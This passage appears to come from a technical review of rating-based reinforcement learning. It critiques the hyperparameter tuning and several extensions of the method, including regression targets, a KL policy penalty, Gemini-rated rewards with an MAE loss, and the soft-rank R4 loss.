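Based on these experiments, Rose and colleagues recommend a version of RbRL with $k=1$, AdamW, two hidden layers, 5% dropout, ArcTan and a learning rate of 0.0005. They don't say which probability formula it uses. They report that, with two rating classes, it beats the original version on Walker and Quadruped and does much better on Cheetah. They also report that its results vary less across different numbers of rating classes and across ten runs, more than most of the tuning experiments used.

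The results are inconsistent across experiments. Walker with two classes scores 923 in the table for $k$, but 564 in the table for dropout and 639 in the table for learning rate. Changing $k$ from 0.1 to 10 moved the Walker score by at most 84 points, so some other difference between the experiments had about four times as much effect as $k$. The descriptions of the experiments don't list the values of the other settings, so a reader can't tell what that difference was. If the learning rate was chosen under conditions where Walker scored around 600, it may not be the best rate under conditions where Walker scores over 900.

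Settings also interact, and a test that changes one at a time can miss these interactions. A higher learning rate may need more or less dropout, and AdamW may work best at a different rate from Adam. Using AdamW with two classes looks doubtful, because Adam had done better when there were few classes. Yet the recommended set includes AdamW, and the comparison with the original version on all three robots used two classes. The full set may still be an improvement, but nobody has removed its parts one by one to see which help.

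Reporting only the setting with the highest average score also tends to overstate performance. If five settings are equally good, the highest score will be, on average, 1.16 standard errors above the true value. With a standard error of 140, which is typical of Quadruped with six classes, the best-scoring setting looks about 160 points better than it is. This error grows as a researcher tries more settings and runs each one fewer times. A second set of runs would probably bring the score back down, and a different setting might well come out on top.

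Patterson and colleagues measured how often this leads to wrong conclusions. They ran four algorithms 250 times on each of six small tasks, at every setting in a large search, and treated the resulting ranking as correct. Then they drew small samples from these runs to simulate 10,000 papers that tuned and compared the same algorithms with fewer runs. With three runs per setting, the ranking was wrong in 7% to 54% of the simulated papers, depending on the task. With 30 runs, the rate was still 22% on one task. These tasks are much simpler than Quadruped, and the algorithms used an ordinary reward, whereas in RbRL the reward model also differs from run to run.

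The usual remedy is to choose settings on one group of seeds and test the best ones on another. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) reports that on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, the best settings from one tuning method did more than four times worse on new seeds. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) suggests repeating the whole search many times with new seeds and reporting the average and spread of the winners' scores. Because this takes a lot of compute, it also describes a lighter version that resamples the runs from a single search. Rose and colleagues don't describe either precaution. If the ten runs of their final test used new seeds, that test is much better evidence than the tables. Even then, it compares a version tuned on these three robots with one that wasn't, so testing on a fourth robot would have been fairer.

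Patterson and colleagues propose choosing one hyperparameter setting for all tasks, based on its average normalized score, and then running that setting many more times. Averaging over tasks reduces the effect of luck on the choice. Rose and colleagues also looked for a single set of hyperparameters that does well on all three robots. But they compared optimizers and learning rates only on Walker, and numbers of layers only on Cheetah, so they could not average those results across robots.

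Settings outside the reward model can matter just as much. *CRAX* lowered PPO's clip value, which limits how far the policy can move in one update, from 0.3 to 0.1. On one task, this raised the scores of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of a method that had been beating them. None of the eight factors that Rose and colleagues varied is a setting of this kind, so a poor clip value could hide the benefit of a better reward model or make a mediocre one look good.

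Five months after recommending a $k$ near 1, the same six researchers set $k=30$ in another study, by Wu and colleagues, without explaining the change. This was three times the largest value in their earlier search. The study's appendix also lists three hidden layers, Tanh and a learning rate of 0.00005, but these settings may describe the policy network, since they are listed for every method, including PPO trained on the environment reward, which has no reward model. That would not explain the change in $k$. The change is harmless if $k$ makes little difference, but if it matters as much as Rose and colleagues suggest, Wu and colleagues compared their new method with a poorly tuned version of RbRL.

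## Adding a regression target and using ratings in the policy update

In the study that sets $k=30$, Wu and colleagues add a second loss to RbRL's cross-entropy. They argue that raters pick a label and also judge how far a clip is from some inner standard, so the reward model should treat ratings as quantities as well as classes. The group's other 2025 extension of RbRL reuses the rated segments to steer the policy away from low-rated behaviour.

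### Ratings as numbers

A regression loss needs a target return for each segment. For a segment of $T$ steps with rating $y$, Wu and colleagues add up the rating once per step and take a logarithm:

$$R^*(\sigma)=\ln\Big(1+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}y\Big)=\ln(1+\alpha Ty),\qquad \alpha=0.5.$$

The loss is the squared difference between this target and the predicted return, $L_{\text{reg}}=(\hat R(\sigma)-R^*(\sigma))^2$. The paper doesn't give a number for $T$. It uses the letter $k$ both for the segment length and for the sharpness parameter. With 50 steps, as in White and colleagues' experiments, the targets are:

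| Rating | Target return | Gain over the rating below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| 2 | 3.93 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 4.33 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 4.62 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 4.84 | 0.22 |

Moving from the worst class to the second worst raises the target twice as much as all the other steps combined. A walker that gets the top rating on two thirds of its segments and the lowest on the rest receives slightly less reward than one that always gets the second-lowest rating. With evenly spaced targets, the first walker would need the top rating on only a fifth of its segments to match the second. The targets therefore mostly reward the agent for avoiding the lowest class, and give it little incentive to turn a good gait into an excellent one.

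Wu and colleagues chose the logarithm to keep training stable, since it compresses large values and a random policy produces mostly low ratings. But the values are large only because the formula adds the same rating 50 times. An average would run from 0 to 5 and need no compression. The sum also makes the targets depend on clip length. The gap between the two lowest targets grows from 2.77 at 30 steps to 4.62 at 200, while the other gaps hardly change, so clip length largely determines how far the lowest target is from the rest.

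The spacing of the targets affects how much a wrong label shifts the prediction. Suppose ten nearly identical clips deserve a 5 and the rater gives one of them a 0. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average target, 4.35, which is about the target for a 3. If the ten clips deserve a 0 and one gets a 5, the average is 0.48, still much closer to the target for a 0 than to the target for a 1. Confusing a 4 with a 5 has almost no effect because their targets are close together.

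The regression loss restores the absolute scale of returns, which RbRL's rescaling removes. It compares the target with the raw predicted return, so if the rater gives every clip a 0, the reward model learns to predict a return of zero for all of them. This could help in tasks where a fall ends the episode. The tasks in the study wouldn't show this benefit, because episodes in the DeepMind Control Suite normally last a fixed number of steps.

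### How the learned weights adapt

An untrained reward model that predicts a return of 0 for everything has a squared error of 23 on a clip rated 5, while its cross-entropy with six classes is around 1.8. Simply adding the two losses would let the regression dominate on such clips. Wu and colleagues let the training set the balance:

$$L=\frac{L_{\text{CE}}}{2\lambda_{\text{cls}}^2}+\ln\lambda_{\text{cls}}+\frac{L_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_{\text{reg}}^2}+\ln\lambda_{\text{reg}}.$$

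The two $\lambda$ values are learned along with the network. A larger $\lambda$ lowers the weight of the corresponding loss, and the logarithm keeps $\lambda$ from growing so large that the weighted loss vanishes.

The formula comes from computer vision. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained one network to label objects and estimate distances in the same image. They interpreted each $\lambda$ as the noise in one task. For a classification task, their derivation divides the inputs of the class-probability formula by $\lambda^2$, which in RbRL would mean learning $k$ from the data. An approximation then replaces this division with a weight on the whole loss. Wu and colleagues use the approximate form, so $k$ stays at 30 however noisy the labels are.

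Setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives $\lambda^2=L_i$, where $L_i$ is the loss that $\lambda$ weights, so the best weight is $1/(2L_i)$. Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, derive the same inverse relation. Losses of 0.5 and 0.1 get weights of 1 and 5. Substituting these weights back gives

$$L=1+\tfrac12\ln L_{\text{CE}}+\tfrac12\ln L_{\text{reg}},$$

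so reducing either loss by 10% is worth the same, whatever its size. *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) points out that any rescaling of a loss then cancels out. This solves the problem of mismatched units. But Wu and colleagues describe the weights as the model's confidence in each component, and a low loss is only a sign of confidence if it comes from a real pattern in the ratings.

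A network that memorises its ratings can push the regression loss towards zero. With $k=30$ and six classes in regular use, the cross-entropy can't get close to zero, because the formula doesn't give the middle classes a high enough probability. The learned weights would therefore shift towards regression just as the reward model starts to memorise wrong labels. Kirchdorfer and colleagues saw a related problem on a set of 40 yes-or-no questions about faces, where learned weights had an error of 9.26% over five runs, against 9.00% with equal weights. They attributed this to overfitting. Learned weights did much better than equal weights on a street-scene benchmark where the losses had very different sizes. With learned weights, the combined network did 9% worse than separate networks, compared with 60% worse with equal weights.

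The weights also take time to adapt. In one of Kirchdorfer and colleagues' experiments, poor starting values distorted the weights for about a quarter of training. Wu and colleagues don't report their starting values.

### Does cross-entropy ignore the order of ratings?

RbRL's cross-entropy loss already takes the order of the ratings into account, although Wu and colleagues add the second loss mainly because they claim that cross-entropy ignores it. For example, with six equally wide classes, $k=30$ and a clip whose normalized return is in the middle of class 3, the cross-entropy loss is 0.66 if the rater gives the clip a 3, 1.50 for a 4, 4.00 for a 1 and 8.16 for a 0.

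The regression target also keeps the order of the ratings, but its spacing is odd because the target for a 1 is closer to the target for a 5 than to the target for a 0.

The two losses favor different spacings between predicted returns. If the reward model hit all six regression targets exactly, the top returns would be so close together that cross-entropy would give a clip rated 5 only a 33% chance of being a 5 and a 32% chance of being a 4. Evenly spaced returns would raise the 33% to 71%. Cross-entropy therefore pushes the returns of the upper classes apart, while the regression keeps them close. Kharyal and colleagues later avoided choosing a spacing by treating ratings as ordinal targets.

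If the combined loss does better, the more likely reasons are that it fixes the level and scale of the returns or that it emphasizes leaving the lowest class. Most early ratings are low, so the difference between a 0 and a 1 may be nearly all the model can learn from the data.

### Results of the combined loss

Wu and colleagues presented the study as a poster at an ICML workshop. They tested six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, in rising order of complexity: balancing a pole on a cart, catching a ball in a cup, spinning an object with a finger, and moving Cheetah, Walker and Quadruped. A simulated rater with hand-set boundaries for each task gave 2,000 ratings, all early in training. The researchers trained the policies with PPO for 4 million steps, using two to six rating classes and ten runs per setting.

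The paper shows the returns only as plots. Wu and colleagues report that the combined loss consistently beat RbRL, and that it beat PPO trained on the environment reward "given a suitable number of rating classes". That condition favors the new method, which had five scores per task to choose from while PPO had one. If the method were exactly as good as PPO at every number of classes, its best score would still beat PPO's on a given task 83% of the time, and on all six tasks about a third of the time. Someone working in an environment without a reward would also have no score to use for choosing the number of classes.

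The comparison with RbRL doesn't have this problem because it holds the number of classes fixed, but it relies on one unexplained choice of $k$.

The ablations replaced the learned weights with fixed weights of 0.5, or dropped one of the two losses. The full method was best in most cases, except on the pole and Walker tasks with two and four classes, where equal weights or regression alone did slightly better. Wu and colleagues conclude that learning the weights is critical, but fixed weights of 0.5 are a weak alternative when the losses have such different sizes. Testing a few other fixed ratios would have been fairer. They also didn't try evenly spaced targets, so the contribution of the logarithm is unknown.

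The version with cross-entropy alone kept its learned weight. This weight only changes the step size and can't change which reward model has the lowest loss, so this version is close to plain RbRL. Any large gap between the two would mostly come from luck or the step size.

Nor did the experiments test the claim about how people rate, because all the ratings were simulated.

### Pushing the policy away from bad segments

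In RbRL, ratings affect the policy only through the reward model. *RbRL2.0* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, also uses ratings directly in the policy update. Its method, later renamed RbRL-KL, treats every segment below the top class as a failure of some degree and penalises the policy for resembling it.

For each class $i$ below the top, the method summarises the states and actions in the rated segments by their average and covariance, which define a bell curve in many dimensions, $D_i$. It does the same for the current policy's behaviour, giving $D_\pi$. The policy then maximises

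$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[\hat R(\sigma)]+\sum_{i=0}^{n-2}\omega_i\,D_{\text{KL}}(D_i\,\|\,D_{\pi_\theta}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The weights $\omega_i$ are 1.0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.06, from the lowest class upwards. With three classes the method uses the first two weights, and with six it uses all five.

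(The printed update subtracts the divergence, which would pull the policy *towards* the failures. The printed divergence also has the wrong sign on the distance between the averages. The two slips cancel for the averages but not for the spread. The text clearly describes a push away, which needs the plus sign above.)

For two one-dimensional bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and averages $m$ apart, the divergence is $m^2/2$ and its gradient is $m$. The push is therefore weakest when the policy behaves like the failures, and it grows as the policy moves away. The term sets no stopping point. The policy can also raise the divergence by making its behaviour less varied, without getting better.

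A single average can also misrepresent a class. If half the bad clips show the walker falling forwards and half show it falling backwards, their average posture is upright, and the term rewards leaning in either direction. The predicted reward has to correct this, but RbRL's loss does not fix the scale of that reward. If the reward model's outputs are twice as large in one run, the term has half as much weight relative to the reward, unless the implementation rescales the outputs. The regression target in the multi-task loss would fix the scale, but neither study combines the two ideas.

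### Results of the policy term

Wu and colleagues compared RbRL with and without the new term on the same six tasks, using three to six classes and ten runs per setting. Each cell gives the mean return and standard error without the term, then with it.

| Task | 3 classes | 4 classes | 5 classes | 6 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 342 ± 48 → 395 ± 41 | 403 ± 61 → 418 ± 59 | 350 ± 40 → 429 ± 43 | 307 ± 40 → 382 ± 34 |
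| Ball in cup | 706 ± 104 → 856 ± 77 | 789 ± 85 → 861 ± 33 | 698 ± 105 → 791 ± 78 | 829 ± 58 → 874 ± 16 |
| Finger | 531 ± 31 → 519 ± 29 | 512 ± 24 → 579 ± 43 | 558 ± 45 → 635 ± 22 | 560 ± 20 → 646 ± 20 |
| Cheetah | 163 ± 42 → 261 ± 48 | 239 ± 35 → 337 ± 48 | 205 ± 16 → 297 ± 29 | 235 ± 46 → 304 ± 38 |
| Walker | 633 ± 49 → 724 ± 31 | 606 ± 44 → 742 ± 51 | 723 ± 41 → 754 ± 33 | 798 ± 29 → 825 ± 26 |
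| Quadruped | 454 ± 89 → 420 ± 44 | 308 ± 62 → 477 ± 70 | 228 ± 40 → 742 ± 51 | 200 ± 46 → 307 ± 76 |

The largest gain, 226% on Quadruped with five classes, is almost certainly a copying error. The unrounded entry, 742.05 ± 50.99, is identical to the one for Walker with four classes, and the other Quadruped scores with the new term are all below 480. Without that entry, the average gain falls from 29% to 21%.

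Only two of the remaining 23 differences, Finger with six classes and Cheetah with five, would pass a standard significance test on their own. But 21 of the 23 favour the new term, which would be very unlikely if it had no effect. This is better evidence than most of the tuning results for RbRL, although it's still unclear why the term helps.

Wu and colleagues' explanation is that the policy learns from graded failures. They attribute the two losses, both with three classes, to low-rated segments forming one broad group. The weights could also be responsible, because each one depends on the class's position counted from the bottom. The term pushes the policy away from the second-best class with a weight of 0.5 when there are three classes, but only 0.06 when there are six.

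Alternatively, the term may mainly encourage exploration. In the paper's pseudocode, all the rated segments come from the untrained policy, so pushing the policy away from them leads to new behavior. Running the method with shuffled ratings would show how much the labels contribute. Wu and colleagues leave the choice of weights to future ablations.

On Quadruped, where earlier results disagreed, the baseline scores for plain RbRL fell steadily from 454 with three classes to 200 with six. This matches White and colleagues' experiments but not Rose and colleagues'. On Walker, plain RbRL again scored highest with six classes.

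The paper doesn't report how many ratings each run used or who gave them. It says the environment reward was used only to evaluate the policies, which would rule out the usual simulated rater. But the table covers 480 runs, and it is hard to believe people rated clips for all of them.

### When a good segment is labelled bad

A wrong label still distorts the reward model, and now it also puts a good segment among the failures that the policy has to avoid.

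Suppose bad clips of the walker average 0 metres per second and good ones average 2, and one in ten clips in the lowest class is actually good. The average of that class rises to 0.2. The term still pushes a policy that walks at 1 metre per second to go faster, at 80% of the strength it would have without the mislabelling if the spreads stay the same. But a policy that moves at only 0.1 is now below the lowest class's average, so the term pushes it to go slower. Mislabelled good clips are therefore most harmful early in training, when the policy still resembles the bad clips, although an untrained walker produces few good clips to mislabel, which limits the damage.

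The size of a rating error also matters. If a rater puts a top clip in the second-highest of six classes, the clip joins a group with a weight of 0.06, but if the rater puts it in the lowest class, the group's weight is 1.0. Giving a bad clip the top label does less harm, because the clip then drops out of the term. The logarithmic targets have the same asymmetry, so raters who are too harsh harm both extensions more than raters who are too lenient do.

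Random mistakes partly average out within each class, but a rater's consistent bias remains. If a rater marks every crouching gait "very bad" even though it works well, the reward model learns to give that gait a low reward and the policy term also pushes the policy away from it, so neither can correct the other. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that people's standards vary and propose collecting ratings from many people and filtering out the noise, but they did not test the method with wrong labels.

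## Ratings from a vision-language model

Luu and colleagues trained RbRL on labels that were often wrong. Their method, ERL-VLM, replaces the human rater with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model from Google. Plain RbRL was unstable with Gemini's ratings because most of the early labels were "bad" and some labels didn't match the image. Human ratings have both faults, so ERL-VLM's remedies may carry over to them. But a model's mistakes can differ from a person's. Gemini doesn't get tired or grow stricter during a session, but it may misread the same kind of image every time.

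### How Gemini rates

Gemini rates in two stages. It first receives an image and a task, such as "open the drawer", and describes how far the task has progressed. It then receives that description in a second prompt and assigns a label, for example "bad", "average" or "good".

In the tests on MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, each segment is a single image, so the predicted return is the reward of one state and the reward model doesn't have to infer which of 50 steps led to the label. The researchers remove the arm from the image so that only the object shows. A single image can't show how the arm moved, so this method only suits tasks where the object's position shows whether the robot succeeded.

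In ALFRED, a simulated kitchen where an agent follows written instructions such as "Pick up the tomato from the sink", Gemini receives a sequence of images and rates every transition between them.

Ratings from a vision-language model are attractive mainly because they are cheap. *CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) reran ERL-VLM on ten tasks with the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. Runs averaged about 3,700 ratings and $0.55 in fees. A person working at the pace of White and colleagues' participants would need more than four hours to give that many ratings.

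### When nearly every label is "bad"

An untrained policy almost never opens the drawer, so nearly all the early images should be rated "bad". This causes the most trouble when every label in a training batch is "bad". ERL-VLM sets the class boundaries by counting the labels in each batch, so the "bad" interval then covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and the other classes have zero width. With these boundaries, the log-odds of "bad" against "average" are $k(1-\tilde R)$, so the loss is lower for images near the bottom of the range, whatever they show. But the rescaling always puts the batch's highest return at 1, so some image always appears to fit its label poorly. Such a batch contains no information about what a better image looks like, but training on it still changes the reward model. Luu and colleagues found that the model ended up predicting the most common class almost everywhere.

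They address this with *stratified sampling*, which draws from each class separately so that every batch contains all of them. They also weight the loss by class frequency so that rare labels count more.

Suppose 90% of the labels are "bad", 8% "average" and 2% "good", and the predicted returns are evenly spread. In an ordinary batch, "good" covers only the top 2% of the range, and at $k=1$ the best image has a 34% probability of getting that label. If each class fills a third of the batch, the probability rises to 43%.

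However, stratified sampling can only repeat images already in the dataset. Gemini rated 50 images per session on MetaWorld, and each batch had 512, so the first ten sessions don't fill one batch. If the dataset contains one "good" image and that class fills a third of the batch, the image appears about 170 times, and an error in its label makes a third of the batch's labels wrong.

On MetaWorld, the imbalance shrank over time because the share of "good" labels rose as the policies improved. On ALFRED, that share hardly changed because an agent usually succeeds only at the last step of an episode.

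### From cross-entropy to mean absolute error

For wrong labels, Luu and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the mean absolute error (MAE) between the label and the predicted probabilities. For a segment with label $c$, the loss is

$$L(\sigma,c)=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}|\mu_\sigma(i)-Q_\sigma(i)|=2\,\big(1-Q_\sigma(c)\big).$$

The labelled class contributes $1-Q_\sigma(c)$, and the other classes together contribute the same amount, because the probabilities add up to 1. The loss on one segment is therefore at most 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

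Now add up the loss over every label the rater could have given. The total is $2(n-1)$, or 4 with three classes, whatever the reward model predicts. Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that a loss with such a constant total tolerates uniform noise. Suppose the rater gives a wrong label with probability $\eta$, and all the wrong labels are equally likely. If $L$ is the loss on the correct label, the expected loss on the noisy one is

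$$(1-\eta)L+\frac{\eta}{n-1}\big(2(n-1)-L\big)=2\eta+\Big(1-\frac{n\eta}{n-1}\Big)L.$$

With three classes and 30% wrong labels, this is $0.6+0.55L$. The noise adds a constant and shrinks the differences between reward models, but the model with the lowest loss on clean labels still has the lowest loss on noisy ones. This holds as long as the factor in front of $L$ is positive, which for three classes means a noise rate below two thirds. At two thirds, all three labels are equally likely and the ratings contain no information. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same noise as a labeller who picks at random in a share $p$ of cases. With three classes, the noise rate is $\eta=2p/3$, so the condition fails only if the labeller always picks at random.

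Ghosh and colleagues also tested the loss on image and text classifiers, with six runs per setting. With 60% of the labels wrong, a network for recognising handwritten digits reached 98% accuracy with MAE and 59% with cross-entropy. The gap was smaller on a set of about 9,000 news texts, which is closer in size to the datasets in ERL-VLM. With 30% of those labels wrong, accuracy was 76% with MAE and 69% with cross-entropy. However, MAE trains slowly, because a label to which the network assigns a very low probability has almost no influence, even when the label is right.

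### Errors the guarantee doesn't cover

Raters confuse neighbouring classes more often than distant ones, so their errors aren't uniform. Suppose Gemini calls a bad image "average" 30% of the time and never "good". The expected loss is then

$$2-1.4\,Q(\text{bad})-0.6\,Q(\text{average}).$$

If the errors were uniform, "average" and "good" would each have a coefficient of 0.3. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the loss would depend only on the probability of "bad". With neighbouring errors, the loss also depends on how the reward model divides the remaining probability between "average" and "good", so the noise can change which reward model has the lowest loss.

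Ghosh and colleagues have another theorem for error rates that differ by class. It requires the correct label to be more likely than any single wrong one, which is reasonable here. It also requires some model to have zero loss on clean labels, which is impossible with RbRL's formula because it never gives a label a probability of exactly 1. MAE can still work without the guarantee. In the digit experiment, it reached 97% when the error rates differed by class, against 58% for cross-entropy.

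RbRL departs from the theorem's assumptions in another way, because wrong labels also move its class boundaries. Stratified sampling also makes uniform label errors uneven across classes. In the earlier dataset, with 90% bad, 8% average and 2% good images, a rater who gives 30% uniformly wrong labels would label about 16% of all images "good", and fewer than one in ten of those labels would be correct. If each label fills a third of the batch, 61% of the bad images in it have a wrong label, instead of 30%. The remedy for imbalance thus makes the noise worse, although the ablations below suggest that using both remedies is still better than using one.

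Luu and colleagues measured Gemini's errors by having it rate images from a successful run of each MetaWorld task ten times. When only the "bad" and "good" labels were counted, Gemini agreed with the benchmark's success signal 90% of the time on Sweep Into (sweeping a puck into a hole), 65% on Drawer Open and 67% on Soccer (putting a ball into a goal). The same image sometimes got different labels, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Accuracy varied by only about four percentage points between trials, and the researchers conclude that the inconsistencies are minor and that MAE can deal with them. But a rater who mislabels the same third of the images every time would show no variation, and MAE handles such errors worst. With two or four classes, Gemini sometimes called a fully open drawer "bad", which the researchers attribute to inherent biases in the model.

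### Results against comparisons from the same model

ERL-VLM was allowed 10,000 queries for each of the three MetaWorld tasks, and 1,500 queries for the 20 ALFRED tasks, or 75 per task. Luu and colleagues show the results from three runs as learning curves, with the ALFRED tasks grouped into four types. If each type counts as one task, ERL-VLM did better than every baseline on six of the seven tasks.

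The most informative baseline is RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that asks a vision-language model which of two images is closer to the goal. Luu and colleagues ran it with Gemini 1.5 Pro and the same number of queries as ERL-VLM. RL-VLM-F matched ERL-VLM on Drawer Open, did worse on the other MetaWorld tasks, and learned almost nothing on ALFRED. They attribute ERL-VLM's advantage to absolute ratings containing more information than pairwise comparisons.

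The ALFRED results have a simpler explanation. The vision-language model rates every transition, so a sequence of 13 images yields 12 ratings, while a comparison of two whole sequences yields one answer. If the budget is measured in queries, ERL-VLM received many more labels, and they also showed which steps were good. Every method also started with three human demonstrations per task, and the two feedback methods used about 1,000 of their 1,500 queries before the agent began to practise.

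The MetaWorld comparison is fairer because each query there returns one answer. But Ni and colleagues got a different ranking when they reran both methods with Gemini 2.0 Flash and about 5,000 labels per task. The table shows final success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Comparisons (RL-VLM-F) | Ratings (ERL-VLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| Sweep Into | 58.0 | 24.0 |
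| Drawer Open | 100 | 100 |
| Button Press | 0 | 33.3 |
| Dial Turn | 72.0 | 2.7 |
| Hammer | 72.7 | 9.3 |
| Peg Insert | 14.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 56.8 | 37.0 |

Both methods were baselines for a new method, so Ni and colleagues had no obvious stake in which of the two won. With only three runs, the 33.3% on Button Press may well be one successful run and two failures. The differences on Dial Turn and Hammer are harder to dismiss. Ni and colleagues blame coarse ratings, which seems plausible for Hammer, where the arm has to pick up the hammer, line it up and strike. Most images before the strike may get the same "bad" rating, while a comparison can show that the hammer is now closer to the nail. However, the rewards learned from ratings followed task progress slightly more closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 over ten tasks, against 0.44 for those learned from comparisons.

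Comparisons also waste some queries, because RL-VLM-F discards answers that give no preference. Gemini 2.0 Flash returned no preference for 43% of the image pairs that Ni and colleagues used to test its labels. Reported success rates also depend on how policies are scored. Ni and colleagues report 58% success for RL-VLM-F on Sweep Into. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report 100% in *VLM-AR3L*, but they tested only the best checkpoint of each run, for five episodes.

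Luu and colleagues also tried ERL-VLM on a real robot arm. People recorded 50 demonstrations of each of three tasks, Gemini rated them, and the policy was trained on this fixed data. It succeeded in opening a drawer 60% of the time, compared with 23% for a policy that copied the demonstrations directly and 37% for one trained with a reward given only at the end of each demonstration. Luu and colleagues didn't test comparisons on the arm.

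### Which changes helped

In ablations on the three MetaWorld tasks, MAE brought the largest improvement over plain RbRL. Stratified sampling and class weights also helped, mainly on Sweep Into and Drawer Open, but the ablations always removed the two together, so it's unclear whether both are necessary.

MAE's large benefit is surprising if the method uses $k=1$, as the printed formula implies, because changing the loss then reduces the influence of wrong labels only modestly. The code builds on White and colleagues' implementation and may use a larger $k$, which would make MAE matter more. With only three runs, the large benefit could also be due to chance.

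Label smoothing didn't help on Drawer Open. Luu and colleagues went back to cross-entropy and replaced each label of 1 with 0.93 and each 0 with 0.03. They suspect that smoothing fails because nobody knows Gemini's error rate. Another possible reason is that smoothing barely changes the training. At $k=1$, it changes the gradient for a "bad" or "good" image by only 0.07 and doesn't change the gradient for an "average" image.

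Luu and colleagues added MAE to RL-VLM-F, but it helped only slightly. They think this suggests that ambiguous pairs are a bigger problem for RL-VLM-F than wrong answers.

They also varied the number of rating classes on two tasks. Two classes worked best on Sweep Into, where the puck is either in the hole or not, and three worked best on Drawer Open, where the drawer can be half open. Four classes did worse on both tasks. They recommend having the model rate a run several times before training and choosing a number of classes for which its labels are consistent.

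More classes may help when the labels are accurate. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on exact labels from a simulator and used its predictions as the reward in three robot-arm tasks, with three runs each. Policies trained with five levels of progress performed almost as well as those trained with the true reward, while those trained with a simple success label performed much worse.

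### Newer models as raters

The same paper tested 22 models on rating robot videos from 1 to 5. The test set had 2,831 episodes with labels checked by people, and each model's score was its average distance from the correct rating. If the correct labels were evenly spread, a rater who always answered 3 would be off by 1.2 on average.

| Model | All episodes | Policy trials rated by people |
|---|---|---|
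| RoboReward 8B (trained for the task) | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 0.94 |

These general models, all from 2025, are still off by most of a class on average, and their accuracy varies a lot between robots and scenes. Gemini 3 Pro had an error of 0.37 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.49 on a set where a robot moved objects without grasping them. A model's average error is therefore a weak predictor of how well it will rate a new task.

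Training on rated robot videos helped more than choosing a larger model. Most of the available videos show successes, which is the opposite of the imbalance in early RbRL training. To correct for this, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues created new examples instead of repeating rare ones. They paired successful videos with instructions that the robot had not fulfilled, and cut other videos short so that the task was only partly done. Without these examples, their smaller model's error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

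A real robot arm then learned two tasks using rewards from each rater, and each policy was tested in 20 trials. When a person gave the reward, the arm moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 75% of trials and opened a drawer in 90%. The success rates were 50% and 80% with RoboReward 8B, and 10% and 45% with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. Twenty trials are too few to show that the person was a better rater than RoboReward, but RoboReward was clearly better than Gemini on the monkey task.

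The errors of newer models are also far from uniform. *VLAW* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model, answered "yes" too often when asked whether a robot had succeeded. *VLAW* therefore counts an episode as a success only if the model gives "yes" a probability above 80%. This threshold greatly reduced the false successes in 40 hand-labelled episodes. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) finds that rewording the instruction can reverse a model's reward for the same behaviour. Rating a few episodes under several wordings would reveal this error, which repeating the same query would miss.

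## Treating ratings as a ranking

RbRL has to place class boundaries because it predicts the label. Ranked Return Regression for RL (R4; Kharyal et al., ICML 2026) trains the reward model only to put clips in the right order. A clip rated "good" should have a higher predicted return than one rated "ok", but the size of the difference hardly matters. R4 therefore doesn't need class boundaries, rescaled returns or a sharpness parameter.

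### From returns to ranks

At each training step, R4 draws one clip at random from every rating class. The reward model predicts a return for each clip, and a ranking operator converts the returns into ranks, from 0 for the lowest to $n-1$ for the highest. Since the set contains exactly one clip from each class, a reward model that orders the clips correctly gives each one a rank equal to its rating. The loss is the average squared difference between the two:

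$$L_{\text{rMSE}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\text{rank}(\sigma_i)-c_i\big)^2,$$

where $c_i$ is the rating of clip $\sigma_i$. In the paper's example, three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and their predicted returns give them ranks of 0, 2 and 1. The reward model has swapped the "bad" clip and the "ok" clip, so the loss is $(1+0+1)/3=2/3$.

Ordinary ranks don't work with gradient-based training. A small change in a return has no effect on the ranks until one clip overtakes another, and then two ranks jump at once. R4 uses *soft ranks* instead, from an operator that Blondel and colleagues published in 2020. In its standard form, the operator gives exact ranks when neighbouring returns are at least $\varepsilon$ apart, where $\varepsilon$ is a setting called the regularization strength. When two clips are closer than that, their ranks slide towards each other. For two clips whose returns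 differ by $d<\varepsilon$, the ranks are

$$\frac12+\frac{d}{2\varepsilon}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac12-\frac{d}{2\varepsilon}.$$

Kharyal and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 1. If the predicted returns in the example are 4.0, 6.0 and 4.6, the soft ranks are 0.2, 2 and 0.8, and the loss is 0.43. Raising the first return slightly now lowers the loss, so training can correct the mistake. They also tried other values of $\varepsilon$ on one task, and 83% of the runs with $\varepsilon$ between 0.065 and 1 learned a successful policy.

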